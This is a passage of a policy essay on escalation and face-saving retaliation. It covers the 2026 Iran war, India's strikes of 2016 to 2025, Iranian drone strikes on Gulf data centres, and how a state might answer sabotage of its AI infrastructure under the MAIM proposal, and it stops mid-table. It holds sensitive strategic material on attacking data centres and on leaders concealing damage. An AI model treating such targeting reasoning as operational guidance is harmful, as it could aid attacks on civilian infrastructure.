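Iran hit nine countries in less than 24 hours and had targeted 14 by the sixth day. In CSIS's *Visualizing Iran's Escalation Strategy*, Yacoubian ranks attacks on military targets as low escalation, on civilian targets as medium, and on critical infrastructure as high. Within three days Iran had reached the top of her scale, hitting airports, ports, data centres and energy sites. By late March, the United Arab Emirates alone had intercepted at least 2,100 missiles and drones. Yacoubian thinks Iran wanted to make the war so damaging that nobody would attack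 it again, a motive of deterrence rather than face-saving.

But she also describes "eye for an eye" replies, which fit poorly with the idea of unrestrained escalation. After Iran accused the United States of hitting a desalination plant, it attacked one in Bahrain the next day. After an attack on its nuclear site at Natanz, it tried and failed to hit Israel's nuclear research site at Dimona. Iran was still choosing some targets to match the attacks against it, as it had matched the number of bombs in June 2025. This time, matching helped the war grow, because each side's attack on a new kind of target gave the other a reason to hit the same kind.

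### From the April truce to December 2026

The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week truce on 7 April. Israel took no part in the discussions. Trump announced a blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April and extended the truce indefinitely on 21 April, according to a timeline in the San Mateo Daily Journal. In May, the Revolutionary Guards threatened to carry the war beyond the Middle East if anyone attacked Iran again (*Iran threatens to strike beyond the Middle East*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

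Israel and Iran exchanged strikes on 7 and 8 June. War on the Rocks' *Strike, Counterstrike, Repeat* (2026) recounts that Iran reportedly shot down an American Apache helicopter on 8 June, after which American forces hit radars and air defences and Iran fired at American bases. The United States struck much harder on 10 and 11 June. Trump then cancelled further strikes and signed an interim agreement with Iran on 17 June.

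The agreement lasted barely a week before an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Michigan Public's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026) describes most of the steps that followed.

| Dates in 2026 | American actions | Iranian actions |
|---|---|---|
| 25–28 June | Struck missile, drone and coastal radar sites | Hit a cargo ship and attacked a tanker, then fired at Kuwait and Bahrain |
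| 7–8 July | Struck air defences, radars and more than 60 small boats; ended a waiver on oil sanctions | Attacked three ships, then fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar |
| 12 July | Struck more than 140 targets | Struck a container ship and declared the strait closed |
| 15–18 July | Restored the blockade; struck northern Iran, bridges and power stations | Attacked a desalination plant in Kuwait |

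Pauses in the attacks did not hold. D'Urso (2026) writes in *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes* that the two sides had "once again" agreed to the pause at the end of June. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reports that their negotiators met mediators in Doha during the pause. Yet within three weeks the United States was bombing bridges.

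The retaliation also stopped growing at a surprising point. In mid-July, Iran killed American troops in Jordan, which Trump had named as his red line for restarting all-out war. A week later, the United States paused its air strikes after nearly two weeks (Ma, 2026). If one side crosses a red line and the threatened war doesn't follow, the line becomes less credible. But the pause also shows that a government can step back from an exchange that has been growing for weeks.

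Iran fired at a base in Jordan within days, and the United States struck back again. A month of relative quiet followed. The American attack on Larak at the end of August was the first known strike on Iranian positions since the July campaign, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Latest News*. Iran responded, and after another exchange Trump promised more strikes in response to Iran's retaliation (Arab News' *US military completes latest strikes against Iran* (2026)). On 6 September, the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said that "the era of proportional responses is over". L'Orient Today observed that Iran had so far done little to put its new doctrine into practice.

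Iran's next attacks were more limited than Ghalibaf's words suggested. After a lull of about two months, the Revolutionary Guards said on 13 November that they had targeted an American radar in Bahrain. They called this retaliation for an air attack on a telecommunications tower in southern Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Guards say they targeted a US early-warning radar in Bahrain* (2026). Targeting one radar in response to an attack on one tower is close to an in-kind exchange.

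On 17 November, Iran launched drones at a radar site in Bahrain, its third attack there in five days, and the American military reported no damage. Hours later, an American jet hit one missile launch site on Qeshm Island, and a local Iranian official said the strike had damaged no homes, businesses or infrastructure (WXXI News' *Iran launches a third round of strikes on Bahrain* (2026)). The next day, Iran's army said its drones had targeted air defences at a base in Kuwait, according to International Business Times' *Iran War Strikes Escalate as US Hits Qeshm Island*.

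These strikes resemble the symbolic retaliation of 2025 more than the war of March 2026. They may also show *T* rising. In June 2025, Trump threatened overwhelming force if Iran retaliated at all, but in November 2026 he answered an attack on American forces by bombing a single launch site. He may have had other reasons for restraint, including strained munitions stocks and his belief that the blockade was working.

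The exchanges soon began to grow again. On 21 November, Iran fired ballistic missiles as well as drones at Bahrain, whose government said the attack had set fire to a civilian industrial facility (The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 268*). The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz heating up significantly*, citing the New York Times, reports that by early December Iran had struck at least 15 merchant ships in about two weeks and American forces were intercepting around a dozen drones a day. It adds that Iranian officials privately say they do not want another all-out war.

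The blockade explains the latest growth in retaliation at least as well as threshold erosion does. Hamidreza Azizi of the International Crisis Group, quoted by WXXI News, thinks Iran is weighing whether escalating to break the blockade would do it less harm than living with it. On 4 December, Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until his government's seven conditions were "fully met". The same day, Trump said new Israeli strikes on Iran would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

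### India's strikes of 2016, 2019 and 2025

India's replies to militant attacks grew more steadily than Iran's.

| Year | What prompted the strike | Greatest depth | Targets | What India declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Gunmen killed 19 soldiers at Uri | A few kilometres across the Line of Control | Militant "launch pads" | The army had no plans to continue |
| 2019 | A bomber killed at least 40 paramilitary troops | Tens of kilometres, outside Kashmir | One alleged training camp | A "non-military preemptive action" |
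| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam | About 100 kilometres, at Bahawalpur in Punjab | Nine alleged militant sites, later air bases and radars | A lasting policy of answering terrorism with force |

In 2016, India sent soldiers across a disputed line and announced that the operation was over. In 2019, it bombed territory that it does not claim. In 2025, it struck Pakistan's most populous province on the first night and military bases by the fourth day. The attacks that prompted these strikes did not escalate in the same way, since the 2019 bombing of Indian troops killed more people than the 2025 shooting of tourists. India was therefore not simply matching its response to the death toll, although the attack on tourists may have caused more anger.

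India's declared doctrine also became broader on 12 May 2025, when Modi told Indians that his policy was a "new normal". India would answer any terrorist attack, would not give in to nuclear blackmail, and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and governments that support them. If militants attack again, an Indian leader who does nothing, or only repeats the 2016 raid, will have to explain why. This is the commitment trap that McClafferty describes, and Modi's speech made the commitment official.

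India's experience fits threshold erosion well, but there are other explanations. India acquired better long-range missiles between 2019 and 2025 and could hit distant targets more accurately. The doubts about Balakot gave it a reason to do damage that satellites could photograph. Pakistan also shot down Indian jets on the first night of the 2025 fighting, which gave India a military reason to attack radars and air bases. If Pakistan had not shot down the jets, India might have stopped at the nine sites, in which case its strikes would have grown much less.

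### Would the war with Iran have come anyway?

The main rival explanation for the 2026 war is that the United States and Israel attacked because Iran was weak, or for other reasons that had little to do with its earlier retaliation. Trump's announced goals were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, keep it from getting a nuclear weapon and end its support for armed groups abroad. He also urged Iranians to overthrow their government. None of these goals depended on how many missiles Iran had fired at Al Udeid.

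The timing supports this explanation too. After Iran's symbolic reply in June 2025, eight months passed without a major exchange. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in December, Israel told Iran through Russia that it would not attack unless attacked, and Iran gave a similar assurance. Israel was preparing a campaign against Hezbollah and may have wanted only to avoid fighting Iran at the same time. Still, neither government acted as though the next round had to come soon.

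Protests then broke out across Iran, and the government killed thousands of people. Trump considered a strike in January but held back. A person close to his administration told reporters that a strike would clearly not have changed the regime (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In late February, Oman's foreign minister said that a nuclear agreement was "within our reach", but Trump said he was "not happy" with the talks, and the bombing began the next day. His decisions seem to have depended on the nuclear programme and the chance of toppling Iran's leaders.

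Iran's weakness probably made it easier to keep its salvo at Al Udeid small in June 2025. Israel's strikes of October 2024 had damaged Iranian air defences and missile production, and Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad had since fallen from power in Syria. A larger salvo would have reversed none of these losses and might have brought American bombers back.

Iran's earlier conduct may still have mattered in two ways. American officials told RFE/RL that Iran's missiles posed an "intolerable risk" to American forces and that Iran might fire them first. The Defence Council's claim that Iran could act before an attack would have made this fear more reasonable, although officials defending a war have a motive to call the danger urgent. According to Vatanka, Iranian analysts believed that Washington wanted to change a situation in which Iran could strike Israel directly and suffer little for it. If they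 were right, the attacks of 2024 helped cause the war by being too bold, contrary to the claim that restraint invited it.

The rival explanation therefore better explains why the war began, and it is a serious alternative explanation for Iran's reply. A government gains little from striking an empty base if its attacker is trying to overthrow it. Khamenei's killing could have produced the same reply even without the exchanges of 2024 and 2025. But Iranian officials had said before his death that they would abandon proportional retaliation, so his killing can't be the whole reason.

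### What two sequences can prove

The Indian and Iranian cases show that a symbolic reply which ends one exchange does not always end the next one, and that retaliation between two states can grow even when both governments claim success after each round. They can't show how often this happens, since people study these rivalries because the violence in them grew. By contrast, Iran and Pakistan exchanged strikes in January 2024, sent their ambassadors back within days and attracted much less attention afterwards.

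Chance could also produce a pattern like India's. If a country carried out three strikes of different sizes in random order, they would run from smallest to largest one time in six. Iran's replies follow that order only if one leaves out Al Udeid.

Two cases also cannot separate the four mechanisms, because several often operated together. Between Balakot and May 2025, Indians got used to air strikes, both air forces learned from their battle, and Modi had reason to think that Pakistan would limit its response. Cabinet minutes might show which of these influenced his decision, but neither government is likely to publish them soon. A researcher could more easily list every exchange since 1945 that ended after a symbolic reply, including those that soon dropped out of the news, and record what each pair of states did over the next ten years.

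## Data centres as targets in the 2026 Iran war

Data centres were among the first targets of the broader retaliation that Iran adopted in 2026. Before dawn on 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents computing power and storage to other companies, so a strike on one building can interrupt a bank and a taxi app at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

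### Confirmed hits and disputed claims

Amazon is the best source on the attacks of 1 March, although The Stack notes that the company took nearly 36 hours to name drones as the cause. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement that the two Emirati sites were "directly struck", while a drone landed near the one in Bahrain. The evidence for the later attacks is weaker.

| Date in 2026 | Site | What the owner or local authorities said | What remains uncertain |
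|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites, UAE | Drones hit both directly | How Iran chose them |
| 1 March | Amazon site, Bahrain | A nearby drone strike damaged it | Whether Iran was aiming at it |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah building, Tehran | A missile hit it | What the building housed, and who fired |
| 1 April | Company site, Bahrain | An Iranian attack started a fire | Whether the damage to Amazon came from a direct hit |
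| 2 April | Oracle building, Dubai | Debris from an interception fell on the facade | Whether Iran hit any Oracle data centre |
| 6 April | Sharif University, Tehran | A strike damaged its data centre | Whether the data centre was the intended target |

Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) identifies the site that burned in Bahrain on 1 April as the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that hosts Amazon equipment. Bahrain's interior ministry did not name the company. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) also reports damage to a second Amazon site in Bahrain that month.

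On 2 April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's media office called the claim "fake news", but w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that the office later admitted debris had fallen on the facade of an Oracle building and hurt nobody. The first denial was therefore misleading, but the debris does not show that Iran hit a data centre.

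Accounts differ on what kind of building the Bank Sepah strike hit. The Jerusalem Post calls it the bank's data centre, and Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) says the strike destroyed it. An Iranian news agency, cited by Reuters in ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026), described it as an administrative building. The bank pays the salaries of Iranian soldiers and Revolutionary Guards, so an attacker had a military reason to disrupt it. An apparent cyberattack had interrupted its services the day before, which makes it hard to tell how much of the later disruption the missile caused.

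The data centre at Sharif University supported Iran's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The Amazon sites were commercial cloud facilities, and there is no evidence that anyone trained frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, at any of the sites in the table. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* notes that AI data centres tend to be far larger than the cloud facilities Iran hit and cost $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity.

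### From outages to lost data

Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones, so that other buildings can take over when one fails. The drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones, and the system could not compensate for the loss. Customers of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank had trouble reaching their accounts, and users of the Careem app could not order taxis or food, according to *Irán coloca en su diana a la infraestructura de inteligencia artificial* (El País, 2026).

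On a global scale the disruption was local and limited, as early reports said, but the damage in the Gulf lasted much longer than a typical cloud outage. In mid-September, more than 130 computing services were still disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five in each. Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones, according to a copy of its notice on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*. EnterpriseAM reports that in Bahrain the company had run out of ways to recover data that customers had not already moved.

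Iranian state media used these notices to support Iran's claims. Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026) presented them as an admission that Iran had "destroyed" the infrastructure, although Amazon was still trying to restore parts of it. After the attack on Al Udeid, Iran had claimed six hits when there was one. This time it needed to exaggerate much less, because an American company was publishing a record of the damage. Gulf governments could not easily play down the damage at home either, because the record was public and anyone locked out of a banking app already knew about the disruption.

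### The reasons Iran gave

Iran first gave a military explanation for the attack. The Fars news agency said Iran had struck the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud, including to run the AI model Claude, but nobody has shown that they used these sites. Researchers at Just Security, quoted in NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*, say that storing American military data in the Gulf would need special authorisation, and that they knew of none.

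About ten days after the first attacks, an Iranian news agency listed the Gulf offices and data centres of large technology companies as "enemy technology infrastructure". On 31 March, the Revolutionary Guards threatened 17 American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia, along with the Emirati AI company G42. They accused the companies of "terrorist espionage", according to NE Herald. Two days later, they claimed responsibility for the strikes on Oracle and Amazon, calling them a response to "the killing of Iranians" (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026).

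Iran made a more specific threat in a video of 3 April. A spokesman for its military command said that if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power plants, Iran would destroy energy and communications sites in Israel and those of similar companies in the region with American shareholders. The video then showed a satellite image of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, whose planned operators include OpenAI. Its location had not been public before. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden from our sight, though hidden by Google."

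### Symbolic, coercive or military?

The attacks of 1 March don't fit face-saving retaliation well. No deaths were reported at the Amazon sites, but there is also no sign that Iran warned anyone or tried to limit the damage. Customers were still without their data six months after the drone attacks, whereas the Pentagon said the strike on Al Udeid left the base fully operational.

The military explanation is weak too. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by a British defence institute, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites, so Iran could have had little confidence that the strikes would weaken those forces. Fars's explanation supports this, because it implies that Iran was still trying to find out what the centres did. Claiming military use still has a legal purpose, because a purely civilian data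 centre is not a lawful target, whereas one that also serves an enemy's armed forces can be if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians.

Coercion, the use of harm or threats to change someone's behaviour, explains more. Gulf states had attracted technology companies with cheap energy, plenty of capital and apparent safety. RUSI argues that damaging this reputation harmed American allies and companies, and Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told El País that Iran wanted to create doubt about whether the Gulf was a safe place to invest. Iran may instead have hit the sites simply because they were large and had no air defences of their own. The NDTV article, by a doctoral candidate at Georgia Tech, points out that data centres were only a few of the civilian targets that Iranian weapons reached. Both explanations could be true, since a commander looking for easy targets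 may also prefer the ones that worry investors.

The later threats were plainly coercive, because Iran was telling companies and governments what to stop doing. On 11 October, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened cables, data centres and AI facilities if the war escalated sharply again (Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, 2026). A week later, parliament speaker Ghalibaf warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies. In late November, Iran threatened American AI infrastructure again and claimed it could cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression (Stephen N R, *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*).

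These threats have had mixed results. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus in September, and a consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several data-centre developers had become more cautious. But construction across the Gulf mostly continued, and Microsoft said that month it would invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030.

Iran also seems not to have carried out its most specific threat, the April warning about Stargate UAE. American forces struck Iranian power stations in mid-July, but there is no report that Iran then attacked the campus. Iran may have considered the warning out of date after the truce. It may also have preferred to leave the campus standing so that it could still threaten to destroy it.

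### Did Iran avenge the Tehran data centre?

After the Bank Sepah strike, Iran's military command said the enemy was "forcing our hand" and promised to attack economic and banking interests linked to the United States and Israel. IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) adds that a spokesman said the strike gave Iran a "free hand" against economic centres. These statements came close to promising retaliation in kind, but they did not mention computing.

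The Amazon strikes of 1 March cannot have been a response to the bank strike, which came ten days later. The attacks claimed on 2 April could have been, but the Revolutionary Guards gave the killing of Iranians as their reason. Gândul's *Iranul vrea să atace cablurile de internet subacvatice și centrele de date* reports that Tehran also described its attacks on data centres as a reply to American bombing of civilian facilities. That description could include the bank but doesn't single it out. No known Iranian statement presents a particular attack as retaliation for the loss of a data centre.

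This is a little surprising, because Iran did answer some strikes in the same war by hitting the same kind of target, such as desalination plants. One possible reason is that describing a strike on a data centre as retaliation for a strike on its own would have required Iran to admit what the missile had hit in Tehran, including the system that paid its soldiers. Iran also had little time to reply separately to the strike on Sharif University, which came two days before the ceasefire of 8 April.

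### The Emirati response

The Emirates mostly defended themselves. By September, Iran had fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at them, far more than at Israel. Interceptions protected many targets, but in early April falling debris set fire to the Habshan gas facilities, and another incident at Ajban injured 12 people, according to Airwars.

Emirati authorities responded with restraint in public. Dubai played down the Oracle incident, and *UAE condemns Iran's 'hostile attacks' across region* (Vujanovic, 2026) reports that the Emirati government was still responding with condemnation when Iran attacked its neighbours in September.

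The Emirates may have been less restrained in private. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had secretly carried out strikes on Iran, including one on a refinery on Lavan Island in early April. That strike started a large fire and stopped much of the refinery's production for months, according to investingLive (2026). Ynet's *UAE secretly struck Iran* says that the government neither confirmed nor denied the report, but pointed to its right to respond to hostile acts. Aaj News' *UAE carried out military strikes on Iran* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify the strikes.

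If the report is accurate, the refinery strike was covert revenge rather than face-saving retaliation. No national election can remove the Emirates' rulers, so they may have felt less need for a visible strike. Secrecy did little to prevent a reply. The Journal reported that Iran responded with a barrage against the Emirates and Kuwait, though Iran was already attacking both countries and might have fired anyway.

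The reports do not connect the refinery with the Amazon sites. Iran had also hit an Emirati oil terminal, so a strike on a refinery looks more like a reply to attacks on energy sites.

### A campus in several places

The clearest Emirati response to the danger facing data centres was a change of building plans. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres. On 11 September, Reuters reported that officials were quietly revising the campus plan and would probably spread the later phases across the country. The report, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), relied on six unnamed people, four of whom described the dispersal. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it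 continuously reviewed the details.

The first phase is expected to stay near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked. Officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. They may also put some data centres underground and keep the most sensitive data inside mountains.

Dispersing data centres reduces the capacity that a drone attack is likely to take offline. Suppose an attacker sends 20 drones, each with a 5 per cent chance of getting through, and a single hit takes a whole site offline. If all 5 gigawatts are in one place, the chance of losing them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and the expected loss is 3.2 gigawatts. If ten sites of half a gigawatt each face two drones, the expected loss is about 0.5 gigawatts. The defenders would have to spread their interceptors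 more thinly, but even if that doubled each drone's chance of getting through, the expected loss would still be under 1 gigawatt. The calculation exaggerates the benefit, because a real campus has many buildings with separate power and cooling, so one drone would not stop them all.

Protecting data centres is expensive, and EnterpriseAM quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that this makes the economics of building in the Gulf look more challenging. The Emirates usually require domestic companies to keep data in the country, but as a cheaper measure, officials let some move it abroad while Amazon made repairs, so that another strike would put less at risk.

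Neither Iran nor the Emirates is known to have retaliated specifically for an attack on a data centre. Both were already under heavy attack, and their leaders could treat the loss of a data centre as part of much greater harm that they were responding to by other means.

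## Symbolic options for a state whose AI infrastructure has been struck

A state at peace that lost a data centre to a single strike could not treat the loss as a small part of a wider war, as Iran and the Emirates could in 2026. Its leader would have to decide how to respond to that loss alone. Writers on AI have discussed such strikes since at least 2023, but they have mostly asked whether a strike, or the threat of one, could stop a dangerous AI project, and have paid much less attention to what the country that was hit would do next.

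### The proposal to deter by sabotage

The main proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), put forward in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, because the rival could then dominate everyone else. States would instead threaten to sabotage the project, starting with covert or cyber operations and going as far as strikes on data centres. If every leading state expected this, none would dare to race ahead. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

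MAIM's defenders say little about a sabotaged state that hits back. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* uses "retaliation" to mean the sabotage itself, as a response to a rival's AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because states would disrupt a project as soon as it seemed an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They think a rival that protects its sites and carries on could justify harsher measures by its defiance, but they do not discuss one that fires missiles in return.

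Both governments could therefore claim to be responding to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. The sabotaged state would answer that it had only trained a model. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that people currently see AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as "beyond the pale". The two governments would disagree about which act started the exchange, as Trump and Israel did in June 2026. In the terms used for earlier cases, the saboteur is still the first striker, whatever its reasons.

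Wildeford and Delaney also think fear of retaliation could prevent the sabotage. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. As one alternative, they describe the United States committing in advance to massive retaliation, which they admit is risky. Karl Mueller points to a weakness in such threats in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A government can hardly make them credible against limited or deniable attacks, and a cautious saboteur would probably start with those.

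Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He argues that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM rests on a constant threat to attack first. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI programmes, make their own programmes harder to disrupt, and keep an ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools". His proposal leaves room for a small reply, but he wants an attacker to be certain that it would suffer consequences, and a token reply would make that harder to believe.

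Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* comes closest to addressing the struck state's choice. It treats the United States as the AI leader and China as the saboteur, and gives rough probabilities for three claims.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China will attack, and will delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
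- If so, the United States will back down to avoid a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage succeeds in slowing AI development. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Face-saving retaliation falls between those outcomes, because a government could retaliate visibly and still accept slower development. Delaney does not estimate how likely this is, and none of these writers appears to have worked out what form the retaliation would take. The case for it has to be inferred from military exchanges over air bases and militant camps.

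### Why a symbolic reply might be enough

Suppose the neighbour's aircraft had destroyed, instead of the rocket-fuel plant, a data centre where a private company was training the most advanced AI model in the president's country. The argument for a symbolic reply has four premises.

- The strike killed few people.
- The government can hide the damage or play it down.
- The neighbour wanted only to stop the AI project.
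- The public will accept an act that does little harm as an answer.

If all four are true, *D*, the least harm that people at home will accept, should be low. The neighbour already has what he wanted, so he can leave a small strike unanswered.

The premise about deaths is the most plausible. No deaths were reported at the Amazon sites that Iran's drones damaged in March 2026. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, partly so that sabotage would kill fewer people. If Zhang is right that people want to balance suffering, a fire in a nearly empty building should create much less demand for revenge than forty deaths at a fuel plant.

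But a saboteur might also kill AI researchers. Delaney ranks repeated assassinations as less severe than missile strikes on data centres. A general might agree, but the domestic audience would probably consider the assassinations worse, because it would learn the victims' names and see their funerals.

### The danger of saying that work continues

A government may be able to hide how much a strike has set back the AI project, even though satellites can see the damaged building. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had saved a recent copy of the model elsewhere. Hiding the setback is easier at a site that trains one company's models than at a commercial cloud site, where thousands of customers notice an outage at once.

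A state that understates the damage to its AI infrastructure may invite another attack, because the neighbour struck to stop the project and wants to know whether the strike worked. Understating damage to most other targets carries little risk abroad.

Suppose that stopping the project is worth 10 points to him on an invented scale, and that another strike would cost him 5 and be certain to work. He strikes again if he thinks the chance that the project survived is above 50 per cent. He puts it at 40 per cent, so he waits. The president then announces that work continues undamaged. She would certainly say so if it were true, and would say so with probability *f* if it were false. By Bayes' rule, his estimate becomes

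0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*f*).

If the leader would make the claim whatever had happened, *f* is 1 and the attacker's estimate stays at 40 per cent. If *f* is 0.5, his estimate rises to about 57 per cent and he strikes again. He waits only if *f* is at least two-thirds, so a leader with a reputation for honesty runs a greater risk of being struck again.

She could protect the site by admitting that the project is ruined, but that would raise *D*. Her public will be calmer if it thinks the damage was slight, but the neighbour will be calmer if he thinks it was severe. She may do best to say nothing about the project's condition and let each audience believe what it prefers.

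### Limited aims and a rebuilt site

The neighbour can say that he objects only to the AI project, and his choice of target supports that claim. But MAIM relies on increasingly severe measures. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the early steps as messages that a rival has crossed a line, and they want those steps to show a willingness to go further. The president's generals could therefore see the strike on the data centre as the start of a campaign. A private assurance from the neighbour might persuade them otherwise, but he could break it the following month.

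*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives another reason to doubt that the attacks would stay limited. Developers can restart from an earlier copy of a model, so sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. A delay may not deter a state that believes its survival depends on AI. According to the essay, a government that relied on MAIM would therefore come under pressure to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

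Even a neighbour that only wants to end the project will want to keep it from restarting. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Each new site would give the neighbour the same reason to attack. One strike each is a natural place to stop when both sides have settled a grievance, but this grievance returns when the struck state rebuilds.

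In a September 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Khoja likened MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Iran's strike on Al Udeid had ended the exchange that June, but five months after the essay, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, partly over its nuclear programme. A symbolic reply to a strike on an AI project could likewise end the exchange but leave the dispute over the project unresolved.

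### Who would demand revenge for a data centre?

No published survey appears to cover what response people would accept to the destruction of a data centre. Delaney thinks the American public cares little about gaining a decisive advantage through AI and would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. If so, many voters might accept a substitute, which would fit Lin-Greenberg's finding that substitutes reduce the political damage from an unfulfilled threat. However, respondents in Punjab preferred escalation after a provocation even when their leader had promised nothing, and a foreign missile strike on a data centre at home would also be a provocation.

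Military officers, ministers and the heads of AI companies would know better than the public what the country had lost. In the original case, the generals feared a second round more than the crowds did. After a strike on an AI project, the elites might instead press for a larger reply. This is an inference, but if it is correct, a display made for television would satisfy the public without satisfying the elites.

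Wildeford and Delaney expect a leader who negotiates under threat of sabotage to be accused of weakness and of giving in to blackmail. They add that anti-war feeling could instead push a government into a settlement it should have refused. Delaney suggests that the United States could avoid appearing to submit by saying it had slowed down because of its own worries about safety. The president could use the same excuse, which would be more convincing if she had voiced those worries before the strike.

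### No agreed equivalent for lost computing power

After the American bombing in June 2025, Iran could announce that it had fired one missile for each bomb, but there is no agreed unit for matching a loss of computing power in the same way.

Suppose the president's country has 2 gigawatts of AI data centres and loses 1, while the neighbour has 10. If she destroys 1 gigawatt of the neighbour's capacity, she matches her own loss in gigawatts, but he loses a tenth of his capacity and she has lost half of hers. To destroy half of his, she would have to hit 5 gigawatts. She could also count the loss in money or in months of delay, and the size of a proportionate reply would differ with each measure. Even if she plans to hit an empty ridge, she has to tell her public that the reply was proportionate, and the neighbour can choose whichever measure makes it look excessive.

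The company that owns the data centre can also complicate the president's account of the strike, because it decides what to tell its customers and investors and may choose not to rebuild. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, although he expects the government to take a larger role once attacks begin. Until then, the president could announce that the damage was slight, and the company could publish a much longer list of losses the next day.

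If the data centre is abroad, the host government, the owner's government and the government that relied on its computing power might all feel entitled to respond. The attacker could then receive two responses to one strike and treat the second as a new attack. Or each government could wait for another to act. A host like the Emirates would also have to consider that a response it did not order could bring more missiles onto its territory. No government is known to have faced this problem over a single strike on AI infrastructure, so these are inferences from Qatar's position in June 2025.

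### Six replies compared

No state is known to have used any of these replies in response to the loss of AI infrastructure, so the judgements below are also inferences. The last column concerns the struck state's position in the AI race.

| Reply | Visibility at home | Clarity abroad | Accident risk | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced strike on a prepared military target | High | High if the warning arrives, though it leaves the project's future open | Highest, because a weapon can miss or someone can stay behind | None directly, but a second round could hit more AI sites |
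| Exercise or missile test | High if the event is unusual | Moderate, since it may look routine or like preparation for an attack | Moderate | None |
| Release of a model or chip | High among people who follow technology, uncertain among others | Low, since it may look like ordinary business or like proof that the sabotage failed | Low physical risk, but a rushed model may have dangerous flaws | May keep customers and staff, or give the rival something to copy |
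| Economic or legal measures | Moderate, and often slow | High, because governments publish the terms | Low | None for a legal claim, but cutting off chips may slow the rival |
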